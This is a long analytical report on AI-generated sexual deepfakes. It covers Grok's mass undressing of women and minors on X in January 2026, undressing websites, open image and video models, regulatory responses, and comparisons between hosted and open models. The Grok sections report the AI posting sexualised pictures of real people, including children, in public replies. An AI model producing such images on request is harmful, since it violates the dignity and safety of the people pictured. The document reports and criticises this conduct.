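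In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, about 95 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies appeared under somebody else's post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as requests for pictures, so they do not measure abuse. Bouchaud also describes a thread in which a teenager had asked for a harmless picture of herself, such as one of her as a ballerina. Other users, apparently men, then asked for degrading and sexual versions, and Grok supplied them in the thread, where each user could see that the previous request had worked.

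The 14-fold rise after Musk's post fits this account. xAI had already released the editing feature, so the feature alone doesn't explain the jump. Musk's example may have made the practice look like a joke anyone could join. But he also has an enormous audience, and within two days newspapers were describing what Grok could do. The totals don't show how many people copied what they saw in a thread and how many had read about it elsewhere.

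There is less evidence about reward, as none of the studies measured whether users gained followers or approval from these pictures. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. X's business depends on attention, so the company had some reason to respond slowly.

### Exposure

The same openness let outsiders document the abuse quickly. Bouchaud collected his data on 2 January and published it on 5 January, and X introduced its first restriction on 9 January. Grok's app had offered adult content for five months before the January reports. Without the public account, governments would probably have taken longer to notice what Grok could do and would have had only scattered examples to confront xAI with.

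Because Grok posted its output publicly, anyone could see it undressing women on request, and 404 Media had reported the abuse by May 2025. This exposure alone did not make X stop it. X acted seven months later, when the images numbered in the millions and several governments were threatening the company.

The Delft researchers asked X for access to its data in late 2025 under a European law meant for such studies. X declined, so they collected the conversations through ten accounts of their own, probably against its rules. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, and argues that non-consensual AI images on the site are a much wider problem than Grok.

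Grok's public replies harmed the women pictured by appearing under their own posts, where friends and colleagues could see them. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January below a sexualised picture of herself. Of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center's sample, 29 per cent were still on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still open it.

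Displaying the pictures publicly seems to have increased the number of deepfakes at first and later helped to reduce it. The rise was immediate and very large. The reduction depended on researchers, journalists and governments, and it came after users had made more sexualised pictures than any known deepfake site had ever displayed.

### Accounts that X could have closed

Being seen may still restrain some people, despite the failure on X. Users there were mostly strangers, many used pseudonyms, and someone despised by one group of readers could amuse another. Midjourney's Discord server was also large and pseudonymous, but moderators were present in its channels and the company sometimes banned people for a single series of images.

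X could have banned users just as easily, and the Delft figures suggest this would have helped. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case were responsible for 56.2 per cent of the total. The nine most active accounted for about a fifth, an average of about 34 cases each in just over five weeks.

The repeat requesters remained active throughout the study. If X had closed each account after its first case, the 839 first cases would still have happened, but the other 687, or 45 per cent, would not, unless the users came back under new names. By then, returning would have required them to buy a new subscription. The reduction could be larger, because the researchers saw only a sample of public conversations, and some users they caught once had surely done it more often.

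User reports did not make up for the lack of effective screening. The Delft paper cites a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported pictures as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. X quickly removed pictures the researchers had reported for copyright infringement, so it evidently had a fast removal procedure but did not apply it to the nudity reports.

Few people at xAI were working on prevention either. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to The Washington Post's account of internal documents, cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A team that small might design a filter, but it could not review what users did.

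Expulsion would have mattered more in a smaller community, because members would have had a reputation to lose. But that would have helped victims only if the moderators objected to the pictures, and moderators of deepfake forums do not.

### What X and xAI answered

Musk's first response put the responsibility on users. He wrote on 3 January that anyone "using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. X said it removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. Under xAI's terms, users are also responsible for what they make. But users had only typed the requests, while xAI's model had generated the pictures and Grok's own account had posted them, so the company was doing more than storing other people's uploads.

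X tightened its rules in mid-January and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Musk said he knew of no naked pictures of minors from Grok, "literally zero". The Center's and Bouchaud's counts of images from X do not directly contradict him, because both included children in swimwear or transparent clothes. But his statement is rather beside the point, since a picture can sexualise a child without nudity. xAI sent many journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

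### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and said in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it was still gathering evidence and had not yet decided whether there were reasonable grounds to find a breach. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

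Ofcom's case does not include xAI. The regulator explained in MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) that the law limits what it can do about pictures people create with a standalone chatbot, so it is examining how X dealt with the risk that deepfakes would spread on the social network. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's website and app. The authorities could therefore pursue the public pictures more easily than the private ones, which were more explicit.

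The European Commission opened its own case against X under that Act in January 2026 and had not reached an outcome by 3 December. The Act obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built it into the service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving such features out of their reports. She also doubts that Europe's new ban on undressing tools, which took effect that week, will achieve much unless the authorities enforce the older law.

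French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider criminal inquiry. They summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised pictures that users had made from her photographs, one of which showed her as a child. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California, saying that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse material without their knowledge. Baltimore brought a consumer-protection case the same month, and British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information.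 The American plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out industry-standard safeguards, a claim about the product's design that applies regardless of who typed the request.

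## Undressing services and open video models

People whom Grok refused in 2026 could easily find another tool. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and abuse online, searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for undressing apps and found links to them on the first page of results each time. According to ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, refused to name any. Those refusals probably made little difference, because search engines linked to the apps anyway.

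In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites where visitors could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual picture or video. The sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month in total, although that figure presumably counts people more than once if they used several sites. ISD cites an earlier Graphika count of 24 million visitors to 34 such services in one month of 2023. The two figures give no sign that the market shrank, but they can't be used to measure how fast it grew, because ISD looked at five times as many sites and included face-swapping tools and general editors that lacked safeguards.

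### How people find the tools

The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. About half were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. A quarter came from search engines, 16 per cent from links on other websites, and 3.6 per cent from social networks. Social networks accounted for 5.8 million visits, including 1.8 million from YouTube, the largest source among them. The true share from social media and chat apps is probably higher, because a link opened from a private message often registers as a direct visit.

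Young people who have made such pictures report finding the tools in similar ways. The charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Two per cent, or about 24 people, admitted making deepfake nudes, and most of them had learned about the tools through app stores, search engines or social media, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. Among those aged 13 to 17, 6 per cent said somebody had made such a picture of them.

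Twenty-four creators are too few to give precise percentages or to establish how many preferred phone apps to websites, chat bots or general chatbots. Thorn also recruited the under-18s through their parents or carers, which probably discouraged them from admitting they had made deepfakes. The answers cover how the creators found a tool, but not what it ran on. Still, people who want to install an image model on a home computer are unlikely to start in an app store, so most of these young people were probably using hosted services.

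Undressing sites hardly tried to keep minors out. Of the 163 that ISD could open from Britain, two checked visitors' ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button and 100 did nothing, although British law had required proper age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. A button is easy to get past. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 47 per cent of minors said they had used a site or app before reaching its minimum age, most often by misstating their age.

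More skilled people gather on 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* compares a long-running 4chan discussion with six Reddit forums over the same five and a half months of 2025. On 4chan, three-quarters of the requests for resources were for models, LoRAs and other tools for making pictures independently, and 30 per cent of the reactions to links for commercial undressing products were negative. Reddit members mentioned or promoted 54 such products. However, the 4chan members were also interested in models they couldn't run at home. They mentioned Grok 1,295 times and Stable Diffusion 1,167 times, though some of those mentions may have been complaints.

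Many people on 4chan could not make the pictures they wanted. They posted 17,702 requests, and the researchers counted answers to only 62. Their software read only text, so it must have missed some answers, but the gap is so wide that a great many requesters must still have received nothing. They could learn to make the pictures themselves or pay a service, and paying was much easier.

### What a service sells

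In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 undressing websites in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, but uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give the operators anyone's picture. Their results therefore describe what the sites advertised, which may be better than what customers received.

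Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, in which a model replaces the clothes in a photograph with a generated nude body, and nine also offered to show the person in a sexual act. At the lowest paid tier, a picture cost 31 cents on average, and the cheapest site charged 6 cents. Eight sites undressed people for free but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid. Half of the sites said in their terms of service that customers needed the consent of the person pictured, but none verified it.

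Operators of these sites have a host's usual controls but use them to raise revenue. Ten sites sold priority in the queue, seven charged to remove the watermarks they put on images, and two charged users to delete their history.

Undressing services reward some customers for recruiting others, an incentive that people running a model on a home computer don't have. Eight sites paid affiliates 25 to 50 per cent of the revenue from people they brought in, and by 2026 one site that ISD examined claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. ISD also found people on TikTok promoting undressing tools in return for free credits.

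### How far the services rest on open weights

Undressing services are the last stage of a supply chain that starts with developers such as Stability AI and passes through repositories such as Hugging Face. An operator can take an open model that somebody has already modified, for instance by fine-tuning it on pornography, put it on a server, and add an upload button and a payment page. The work gets easier at each stage, and the customer needs no skill.

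People can also pay someone to modify a model for them. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI work on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, where some sellers would train a sexually explicit LoRA to order. About 83 per cent of the offers had features that could produce deepfakes, and 88 per cent broke Fiverr's policies.

An operator can also open an undressing site without modifying a model. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold access to their model through a programming interface, for $20 to $299, so that other people could open undressing sites. ISD looked closely at 28 of the 181 sites in its study and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. The number of models in use may therefore be far smaller than the number of sites.

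Outsiders can't see which models undressing services use. Gibson and colleagues report that "many" of the sites described themselves as built on open-source models, but they give no count and did not test the claim. An operator might mention Stable Diffusion simply because customers have heard of it. ISD writes that such tools typically run on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it did not test the 181 sites either.

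*From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 41 days of posts from 4chan's board for adult requests in early 2026 and identified 15,902 sexual fakes among the images. It ran most of these through a commercial detector that estimates which model made an image. The detector attributed 42.4 per cent to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux, which puts the estimated share from open models at about 58 per cent.

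For undressing services, though, this evidence has a large gap. The researchers left out 2,363 photographs in which only the clothes had changed, because the detector tends to classify such pictures as real, but these are mainly what undressing services sell. The detector also identifies only the model, not the computer it ran on, so it may not distinguish a paid site's picture from one made on a home computer if both came from Stable Diffusion.

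There is a commercial reason to expect most undressing services to use open weights. An operator who built a service on OpenAI's API would have to get every request past OpenAI's filters and could lose the account at any time. An operator with a downloaded model faces neither problem. But the trade did not need open image generators to start, since an undressing program called DeepNude appeared in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion and its successors let operators offer a much better product with very little work.

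Most of today's undressing services are probably built on open-weight models, but nobody has measured the share. A teenager who could never install Stable Diffusion can still use it through such a service without knowing the model's name.

### Ten families of open video models

People have been using open video models to make sexual material, as they did with image models. To find out which video models they used, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face in October 2025 for general-purpose video models released since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads in the past month. They counted all versions from one developer under the same name as one family and found ten families, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x.

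They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count results, but most displayed no usable totals. They chose six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual, as well as Civitai and an archive of material removed from it. On Reddit, they searched for each family's name and compared the general forums with the sexual ones. For models on Civitai and the archive, they counted results with the adult filter on and off and treated the difference as sexual. For videos on Civitai, they searched for three explicit words and compared the results with all those shown when the filter was on.

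A popular model will appear often in any search, so the researchers calculated

ratio = share of sexual results / share of other results

A ratio of 1 means a family is as prominent in sexual material as in everything else. The table gives both shares for five of the ten families, sexual share first.

| Family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
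| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4.4% | 0.7% / 13.6% | No data |

Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91 per cent of the other videos, a ratio of only 1.04. People on Civitai were using Wan for nearly all their videos, so its large share of the sexual ones doesn't show any special leaning towards sexual material.

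The other two comparisons do suggest that Wan is disproportionately sexual, with ratios of 2.54 on Reddit and 1.50 among the archived models. Neither is conclusive, because the Reddit result depends on which six forums the researchers chose, and an archive of what Civitai removed is likely to lean towards sexual models. Still, Wan was the only family above 1 in all three comparisons. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but this is harder to accept because each exceeded 1 in only one comparison, and LTX-Video's ratio ranged from 0.04 to 2.33.

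As in their work on Stable Diffusion, the researchers used sexual material in general as a proxy for NCII. The 4chan collection is more relevant, because most of its 8,203 videos are fakes of real people. The detector attributed 66.5 per cent of the collection to Wan and 7.3 per cent to HunyuanVideo. Wan's share was higher for private individuals (70.7 per cent) than for celebrities (61.0 per cent), probably because Wan, like the image editors on Hugging Face, needs only one photograph.

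All ten families are open, so comparing them can't show whether open models are worse than hosted ones. Kamachee and colleagues made one comparison with a hosted model, xAI's Grok Imagine, in November 2025. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7 per cent of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, with a ratio of 0.58. Within weeks, people were using Grok to make millions of sexualised pictures, which suggests that a low ratio is a poor predictor of how people will use a model even a month later.

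### What the video developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues also searched the ten developers' technical reports and licences for safeguards against sexual misuse. Five licences prohibited NCII, but a prohibition is the safeguard that developers of open models are least able to enforce. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering sexual material from Wan's training data. The report on Cosmos, another of the ten, described tests for sexual content. No developer reported removing a model's sexual abilities after training, releasing it in stages, or testing it after fine-tuning on pornography.

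That last omission is the most serious because fine-tuned versions cause much of the harm, and a developer learns little about what people will be using a month later from testing the original model. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only CogVideoX's replied. It said briefly that it had done some filtering and testing, but didn't specify what kind.

Some of the others may have done more than they published, and the researchers read only reports available in English. What developers disclose is also a poor guide to how people use their models. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet the model accounted for less than 1 per cent of the sexual results in both comparisons that included it. Its developer may have filtered the training data without reporting it, or the model may have been bad at generating bodies or awkward to run. Without better reports, nobody can learn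 from Mochi 1 how to release a video model that people don't use for this purpose.

### Counts of AI-generated child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In January 2026 it announced this as a 26,362 per cent rise, a percentage that is so large because the 2024 count was so small. The increase is still grave, and it fits what happened to video generators over the same period.

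In the United States, companies and members of the public send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Kamachee and colleagues cite NCMEC figures showing that reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These include reports of grooming guides and undressing apps as well as pictures. For 2025, *It Takes a Forum* cites more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate abuse material from prompts or uploaded images. This category is narrower, so the lower number doesn't show that the problem shrank.

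None of these figures measures production. The IWF counts what its analysts find, so the total depends partly on where they look. An NCMEC report may concern an attempt that a filter blocked, so that no picture exists, or one file that several people reported. A company that starts scanning prompts will send more reports even if its users' behavior doesn't change. Someone who makes a thousand such pictures on their own computer will generate no reports unless they share them or the police find them. The figures therefore give more weight to hosted services, where somebody else can notice the activity.

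### Whom each measure binds

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) sorts the technologies behind these pictures into five layers: those that create the pictures, distribute them, help people discover the tools, keep the websites running, and collect the money. Most action so far has affected only one layer at a time.

App stores are one way people find undressing services. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, with 705 million downloads between them. The two companies deleted most of these apps, but in March ISD could still find others with common search terms. In June, the same searches returned nothing. Google and Apple can evidently remove such apps when they want to, but these searches find only apps that advertise undressing. General photo editors that can also undress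 people are harder to catch.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 over advertisements for its undressing app. These cases bind only the defendants, who can be hard to find. One of the busiest sites in ISD's collection belonged to a company registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service fell under Estonian law. ISD also found that Meta's own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, ran more than 600 identical advertisements for one undressing tool between April and July 2025.

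Payment companies forced Civitai to ban models of real people, but undressing services are less exposed to such pressure. Of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues examined, 17 took cryptocurrency, and five of those took nothing else. ISD found that some sites' card payment pages looked ordinary but passed the money through a cryptocurrency company. Web infrastructure companies may have more leverage, since about three-quarters of ISD's 181 sites relied on Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages. ISD has no evidence that either company knew what it was serving, and an operator who lost one supplier could quickly move to another.

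Legislation has moved from the people who share pictures towards those who make them and supply the tools.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII, and platforms that carry it | Publishing has been a crime since May 2025; platforms' removal duties began in May 2026 |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | People who make such images of adults without consent, or ask others to | In force since 6 February 2026 |
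| UK ban on supplying undressing tools | People and companies that provide the tools | Became law on 29 April 2026; not yet in force that June |
| EU ban on AI systems that make NCII | Developers and users of systems designed for it or lacking reasonable safeguards | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The American law does not cover someone who makes a fake nude without sharing it, or someone who publishes the model, LoRA or guide used to make it. The British creation offence covers the maker, and the British ban on tools is aimed at suppliers of undressing services. British law only partly covers the places where people find these services, because the Online Safety Act does not fully apply to app stores.

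Regulators have had only days to apply the European ban, which may also cover general image editors. They will have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard in an open model when users can remove most of its safeguards.

### Making pictures in private

People who make sexual fakes have noticed that the law treats sharing more severely than possession. *It Takes a Forum* describes experienced 4chan members moving material to private groups on an encrypted messaging app. One member said that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law", though a court might disagree. Experienced members wrote 8 per cent of all posts but a third of those that mentioned the app.

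Most people on the forum were less cautious. The study began a few weeks after the Take It Down Act made publishing such pictures a crime. Bernardo Medeiros, one of the study's lead researchers, says in the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* that the Act did not deter the 4chan community from posting them. Nearly all posters were anonymous and saw little sign that anyone would pursue them.

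In May 2026, 4chan abruptly closed its board for adult requests, and platforms' duties under the American law took effect. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published that September, reports that members of the site's technology board wrote more than 36,000 posts containing at least one of 41 terms related to AI image-making between 20 May and 8 September. Such posts became more frequent in late June and peaked in early August. Members shared dozens of guides to running image models on their own computers. The guides rarely mentioned fakes of real people, but the replies often came from users who wanted to make them.

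Open Measures attributes the increase partly to these users, and posts that also contained sexual terms often rose at the same times. It doesn't follow that the law drove people to make pictures at home, because the board closed in the same month the new duties began, and nobody can separate their effects. The count also starts on 20 May, with no earlier period for comparison. Most of the 36,000 posts may have concerned harmless uses. Interest in independent tools had already dominated requests for resources on 4chan the year before.

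Some people move from requesting pictures to making them. *It Takes a Forum* reports that 172 members with user names posted generated pictures, and that 71 of them had first appeared in some other role. Forty of those 71 had interacted beforehand with members who shared guides and solved technical problems. These numbers are small, and the members might have learned anyway, but one patient teacher can evidently replace much of what a paid service offers.

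A picture that stays on its maker's computer does less damage than one a whole school has seen, so a law that discourages sharing can help even if it doesn't reduce the number of deepfakes. But the maker may still publish a private picture years later. Britain's creation offence applies even if nobody else sees the picture, although the police would need a reason to search the computer.

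## What the cases show when compared

The seven cases, from Midjourney to the undressing services, combine the five components of a moderated platform in different ways. The table lists each case's components, its rule on images of real people, and the best evidence of what users did.

| Case | Weights stay on the host's server | Automatic screening | Traceable accounts | Others see the pictures | Moderators who can ban | Rule on real people | What happened |
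|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, 2022–24 | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Mostly paid, under nicknames | Mostly | Yes | No harassing or misleading pictures | Famous political fakes; sexual fakes uncounted |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if shared | Company reviewers | No public figures; no uploaded faces from July to September | No known large-scale NCII |
| Stable Diffusion after release | No | Removable | No | No | No | Licence terms only | Sexual fakes of celebrities, then of private people |
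| Civitai until May 2025 | No | Of pictures, not models | For uploaders | Yes | Yes | No sexual pictures, but likeness models allowed | 14.9 million downloads of "celebrity" models by the end of 2024 |
| Hugging Face's image editors, 2026 | Yes, but anyone can download the models | Rare | No payment needed | No | Mostly after reports | No sexual content without consent | 61% of requests to decoys sought to undress or sexualise someone |
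| Grok on X, January 2026 | Yes | Little until mid-month | Yes, many under pseudonyms | Yes | Yes, but repeat offenders stayed | No real people in revealing clothes, from 14 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days |
| Undressing services | Yes, though the models are probably open | No | Some payment, often in cryptocurrency | No | No | Consent clauses that nobody checks | 40.1 million visitors a month to 181 sites |

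The visibility column is a poor guide to the outcomes, because Grok's pictures were at least as public as Midjourney's, and DALL-E 2's were private. The weights column is also a poor guide, because undressing services keep their models on a server too. The screening column fits better. Sexual fakes were plentiful where screening was missing, rare or removable, and Civitai screened pictures but let the models through. However, with only seven cases, one column could fit by chance, and the last column mixes counts of pictures, downloads, requests and visitors.

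### Cases that differ in only a few ways

Some narrower comparisons hold more factors constant. After Stable Diffusion leaked in August 2022, nearly the same model ran on a supervised server and on private computers. Comparing the two tests all of the server's controls at once, so it can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the moderators.

Grok's public account allows a comparison over time. Its pictures stayed public throughout January 2026 while their content changed, so having a public audience can't alone explain the change. X began charging users and apparently added a filter within days of each other, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

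The Center for Countering Digital Hate's first election test compared Midjourney, where other users can see the images people make, with ChatGPT, which banned images of politicians. ChatGPT did better, so a clear rule enforced by a filter can evidently work without a community watching. The test did not cover sexual deepfakes, where onlookers might matter more.

A company that runs a model on a server can refuse requests, but it may not do so. Hugging Face's image editors and ChatGPT both run on a server, and people use both privately in a browser, so they share most of the features people use to distinguish hosted models from open ones. But ChatGPT refuses to undress people, while most of the models tested behind the leading Hugging Face editors would do it, and few of the editors added a filter.

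Two comparisons involve only downloadable models. Comparing Stable Diffusion's first two versions roughly isolates the effect of filtering the training data. Comparing Civitai before and after May 2025 isolates the effect of a wider rule, because the members and moderators stayed the same, but nobody counted the pictures.

### Why none of these is a controlled comparison

People choose which image generator to use, rather than being assigned one at random as they would be in an experiment, and those who want a fake nude choose a tool that will make one. A strictly moderated service may therefore produce fewer deepfakes partly because its rules have driven these users to other tools.

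Outsiders can also inspect some services much more easily than others. The Delft study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, was able to sample about 2 million conversations because X lists Grok's public replies on one page. The researchers' accounts visited that page at random times and collected the latest twenty or so replies. No such page exists for images made on home computers. Even the audit of Hugging Face left out private and restricted Spaces, as Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge. Hosted services therefore have many documented failures, while a picture made at home is documented only if somebody shares it.

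The pictures people share are a skewed sample. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that fakes of private individuals rarely left the 4chan thread where they first appeared, whereas fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. Among the celebrities, the 50 most targeted accounted for 38 per cent of the material. A researcher who looked only at widely shared pictures would conclude that deepfakes mainly affect actresses.

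In that 4chan collection, 55.8 per cent of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The paper calls this a significant shift in targets. Some of the increase surely does reflect such a shift, since newer tools need only one photograph. But the earlier research covered sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, so part of the increase comes from studying different sites. On X, the Delft researchers classed 22.7 per cent of Grok's targets as private individuals. The two studies drew the line between public and private differently, but the gap between their figures is still a reason not to treat any one site as typical.

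The choice of tool also varies with the target. SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model of 2023, accounted for 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images in the 4chan collection but only 18.2 per cent of the others, probably because so many ready-made LoRAs of celebrities are available for it. A study of celebrity fakes would therefore overstate the risk SDXL poses to private individuals.

Differences in popularity distort the total deepfake counts. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users when its surge began, while DALL-E 2 had about 1.5 million users in all when it dropped its waiting list. Even if the same share of each group had made deepfakes, Grok's users would have made many times more. A fair comparison would use deepfakes per user or per picture, but usually only the host knows how many people used its service and how many pictures they made.

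Units can also change when one source repeats another's figures. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) says that the two platforms sent over 5.7 million users to undressing apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose research it summarises, had counted about 5.7 million visits, not users, from all social networks combined. YouTube was the largest source, with 1.8 million visits, so YouTube and X together can't have supplied more than 3.6 million.

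The models also differ in quality. Midjourney's painterly style in 2022 and Stable Diffusion 2.0's poor celebrity faces would have limited deepfakes under any rules. DALL-E 2 operated in a year when hardly any tools could edit a stranger's photograph convincingly, so its good record doesn't show that the same safeguards would have limited deepfakes by Grok's users in 2026.

A host can do well on political fakes and badly on sexual ones, or the reverse. Early in 2024, DALL-E 3 apparently produced the sexual pictures of Taylor Swift in Microsoft's product, but it produced no misleading pictures of Trump or Biden when the Center tested ChatGPT. Ranking hosts by deepfakes in general would require deciding how to weigh the harm of political fakes against the harm of sexual ones.

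### People who go elsewhere

Suppose 1,000 people try to make a deepfake with a hosted generator, and the host stops 800 of them. These numbers are invented. If a quarter of the 800 move to an open tool and succeed there, 600 fewer people make a deepfake than if the host had refused nobody. If nine tenths move, only 80 fewer do. In general,

reduction = N × b × (1 − d)

where N is the number of people who try, b is the share the host blocks, and d is the share of blocked people who make the deepfake elsewhere.

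When most blocked people move to an open tool, the host can achieve little more on its own. With d at 0.9, a perfect filter would raise the reduction from 80 people to 100. If the open tool became harder to find or use and d fell to 0.5, the existing imperfect filter would produce a reduction of 400. When d is high, therefore, a repository that removes models or a search engine that stops listing undressing sites may prevent more deepfakes than the best-moderated generator.

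Grok provides the best evidence about N, because its output rose 14-fold within days. Many of the people who made these images had probably never looked for an undressing site. A lax host can therefore increase the total number of deepfakes even when open tools already exist, because it popularizes the idea and makes it effortless to carry out.

Tests of filters give only loose evidence about b because the testers choose difficult prompts. The Grok figures from before and after 14 January are closer to real use, but they don't distinguish people whom the filter blocked from people who wouldn't pay.

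No study has measured d directly, because none has followed people after a host refused them. The closest evidence is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's finding that activity rose on three forums after MrDeepFakes closed. However, that closure removed a place to share deepfakes, not a tool for making them. The results also differed between categories on one forum. Posts labelled as AI-generated increased, while posts labelled "Fakes" showed no clear change. "Celebrities" had about 65 fewer posts a week than the researchers estimated it would have had without the closure, though this drop could be due to chance. The researchers warn that users may simply have changed their labels.

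Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see a parallel in the 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed, and within months advertisements and visitors increased on sites beyond the reach of American courts. Such a rise shows that d is above zero. To calculate d, researchers would also have to count the people who gave up, which is difficult because those people leave no posts.

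Another weakness of the formula is that it counts people, and a few people make a great many pictures. One provider on 4chan made 780 of the 24,105 fakes in the collection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 600 of the 800 blocked people want one picture each and a tenth of them move, while the other 200 want 20 pictures each and nine tenths of them move. The number of people in the blocked group who make deepfakes then falls by 70 per cent, from 800 to 240, but the number of pictures falls by only 20 per cent, from 4,600 to 3,660.

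Neither percentage suits every purpose. If each casual user had a different classmate in mind, the 540 who gave up spared as many as 540 women. But skilled providers also make pictures for others. On 4chan, requests for fakes of private individuals outnumbered those for celebrities nearly three to one, and the people asking generally lacked the skill to make them. A single provider who moves to an open model can serve many people whom a host has refused.

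### The least restricted model

If d were always close to 1, moderation by one host would be nearly pointless. Casper and colleagues lean towards this view in their 2022 article, where they argue that "the weakest access link" determines how accessible a technology is. In a reply to a reader, one of them wrote that if others copy a safe system and release the copy openly, the original's safety measures "were not effective".

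This argument holds for determined people but is less convincing for everyone else, because most people will never download a model even if anyone can. The article appears to accept this, since it recommends filters and limits on access even where users can get round them, on the grounds that the extra effort may hinder abuse.

The argument also depends on whether the open model can do the same job. Stable Diffusion could not depict private individuals at first, but the open image editors and video models of 2026 can, so the argument is now stronger when the victims are private individuals.

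Casper and his co-authors concluded that a government that wants to act should start with the companies that first develop an ability, because they are few and rich and their imitators are more numerous. One reader answered that if OpenAI held back, somebody else would go ahead, and complained that the article gave no estimate of the number of victims. The reply cited a 2019 count of about 15,000 deepfakes online, when the tools were far worse.

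Another reader compared image generators with cameras, which society leaves alone even though some people use them for voyeurism. The comparison works quite well for an open model but badly for a hosted one, because a host produces every picture itself and can refuse, while a camera maker has no part in taking the photograph.

### What an open release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, look only at marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already allow. They propose that anyone who claims a danger should

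1. say who would do what, and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies a framework for assessing the risk that open models add beyond existing technology to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and finds six of them incomplete. The study of disinformation, for instance, did not cover existing defences or give evidence of added risk. Open models may still cause political harm, but this study did not show it.

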